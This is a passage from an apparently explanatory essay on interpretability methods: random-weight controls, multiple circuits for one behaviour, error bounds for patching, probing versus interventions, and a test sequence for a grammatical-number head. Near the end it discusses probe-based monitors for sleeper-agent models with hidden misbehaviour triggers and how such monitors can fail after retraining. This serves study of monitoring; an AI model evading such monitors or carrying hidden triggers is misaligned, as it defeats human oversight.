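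They propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and counting how often those copies do as well as the trained one. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for it to fall below 0.05. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the apparent effects. Several other controls, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random or resetting a single block of the network, take at most one extra run.

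The meaning of a failed control depends on the claim. A random network still preserves a great deal of information about its input words, so a probe that finds sentiment there can be right that sentiment is decodable, but it would be wrong to credit the finding to training. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network a very low bar and want researchers to test more specific alternatives as well. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

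### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a trained network that passes such controls may have more than one valid explanation. In the four-unit network, {u1, u4} and {u2, u4} are the smallest circuits that still work when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. They are mirror images, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues analyse a similar example and recommend reporting all the equally good explanations rather than an arbitrary one.

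A different intervention can narrow the set of possible circuits. If the researcher gives the units outside the circuit their values from the *opposite* input, {u1, u4} fails on a = 0, because u2 is now 1 and pushes the score up. The smallest circuit that works is then {u1, u2}. It doesn't need u4, which has the same value on both inputs. This example illustrates Méloux and colleagues' general point that patches from other inputs tend to distinguish explanations that ablation can't. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends on how they set the units outside it.

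Méloux and others (2025) enumerated every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits per behaviour and several interpretations per circuit, and the number grew dramatically with network size. That paper also finds structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible subsets grows so fast with model size that some very different subsets must add up to almost the same output, and if the model's margin is large enough, the small difference can't change the answer.

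Alternative sufficient groups of neurons seem to be more common for some inputs than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each of several neuron groups, of the kind a study would report as a circuit, in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

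The evidence conflicts on whether different circuits behave alike under every intervention. If they did, it would matter little which one a study reported. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that its circuits carry out the same function, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the example inputs with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

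The size of a circuit's units creates another problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent from input to input, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied between inputs of the same task. A circuit of either kind can be necessary and sufficient but still poorly describe how the model does the task in general.

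The evidence from commonly used experiments often fits several candidate algorithms. People who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm might object that this only means the search isn't finished. Méloux and colleagues accept that there may be one true algorithm, but answer that the evidence still has to single it out.

### Error bounds for causal claims

Most studies report an ablation or patching effect as a single average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds an error bound. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and then uses a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the gap that a patch closes. After n independent tests, the true average lies within

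√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n has to be at least 738.

This simple bound holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. A researcher who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good needs a wider bound that stays valid at every step. One who scans many units and reports the best needs another correction, most simply dividing δ by the number of units. For 144 heads, this raises the number of tests needed per head from 738 to 1,732.

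Other bounds require fewer tests when scores vary little. Asiaee tested a 13-head circuit for GPT-2's name task, in which patching closed 97.2% of the gap on average. A simple bound that allows repeated checking required 1,875 tests to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at least 90%, while one that adapts to the variation required 102. Such error bounds are therefore practical, at least for small models.

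Even with a narrow bound, a claim covers only the interventions tested. Asiaee also compressed a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When the test swapped each retained unit between two images with 10% probability, the compressed and original networks agreed 99.0% of the time; with 50% probability, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but for different sets of interventions. The scores in the name task also count any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the overshoot that can reveal an inflated patch. As Asiaee says, the method reduces uncertainty about an estimate but can't establish that the estimate measures the right thing.

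### Whether a probe needs causal support

Probing spread after 2018 because models such as BERT and GPT-2 worked far better than their predecessors and were too large to inspect neuron by neuron. Mueller and colleagues suggest that probing's weaknesses, including inconsistent baselines and untested causal claims, encouraged researchers to move to interventions later.

Millière and Buckner give a philosophical reason for preferring interventions. According to the mainstream theories they cite, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition. A suitable intervention can test the other two by making the network err in a predictable way.

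A 2021 study of BERT used an intervention to test a much more specific prediction than a general loss of accuracy. The researchers looked at sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the author that the critics admire is". They altered the model's activations to encode that a word was inside such a clause, or outside it, when the opposite was true. If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb, one change should increase its errors and the other should reduce them.

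Barez and colleagues agree that probes can't support causal claims, but they defend using probes for monitoring. Their example is the detector for sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden trigger for misbehaviour. The detector is meant to warn when the model is about to misbehave, and it can do that by reading a signal that plays no part in causing the misbehaviour.

That defence is sound while the model stays fixed. A monitor has to be accurate on the cases it will meet, and patching experiments can't replace the direct test of that, which is its error rate on realistic cases. Causal evidence becomes relevant when the model changes. A monitor that reads u3 is right about the input every time, but the score doesn't depend on u3, so further training on the task would do nothing to keep the monitor accurate. If u1 and u2 both stopped tracking the input, the network would start giving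 wrong answers and training would correct them. A signal the model relies on is therefore safer for a monitor that has to survive retraining, though the monitor's accuracy still needs to be tested again afterwards.

### An order of tests for one claim

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head in a language model carries the subject's grammatical number, which determines whether the model continues with "is" or "are". Quick tests can come first, and each later test can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

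1. **Write the sentences.** Each needs four versions, such as "The key to the cabinet", "The key to the cabinets", "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets". This makes the subject's number independent of the nearest noun's number. The researcher sets some of the sentences aside for the final step.
2. **Probe the head.** A linear probe on the head's output at the last word should predict the subject's number on new sentences in all four versions. It should do better than the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Failure would count against the claim that the head holds the number in a simple form.
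3. **Patch in both directions.** Moving the head's output from "The key to the cabinets" into "The keys to the cabinets" should shift the margin towards "is", and the reverse patch should shift it towards "are". Each direction needs its own figure, because redundancy can hide the effect in one of them.
4. **Patch from control sentences.** A source that changes only "cabinets" to "cabinet" should have little effect, or the head may be tracking the nearest noun. So should a source with a different subject of the same number. Quirke's "add" head failed a check of this kind.
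5. **Ablate the head.** At least two stand-in values are necessary, because one of them may do damage of its own. If the margin barely falls, the researcher can ablate the head together with likely backups.
6. **Check other behaviours.** The same interventions should have much less effect on unrelated predictions, such as verb tense, and random heads from the same layer should have much less effect on "is" and "are".
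7. **Look at individual sentences.** The signed effect on each one may reveal that the head matters only for plural subjects, or only when the subject is close to the verb.
8. **Repeat the main tests on the reserved sentences.** The result should come with an error bound, corrected for the number of heads that the researcher examined before settling on this one.

If a head passes the patching tests but not the ablation test, it carries the subject's number along one of several routes. If ablating the head harms the model's performance but patching it doesn't move the verb in the right direction, the model needs the head for something else, such as a constant signal that a verb comes next. If only the probe succeeds, the number can be decoded from the head, but the researcher doesn't yet know whether the model uses it there.
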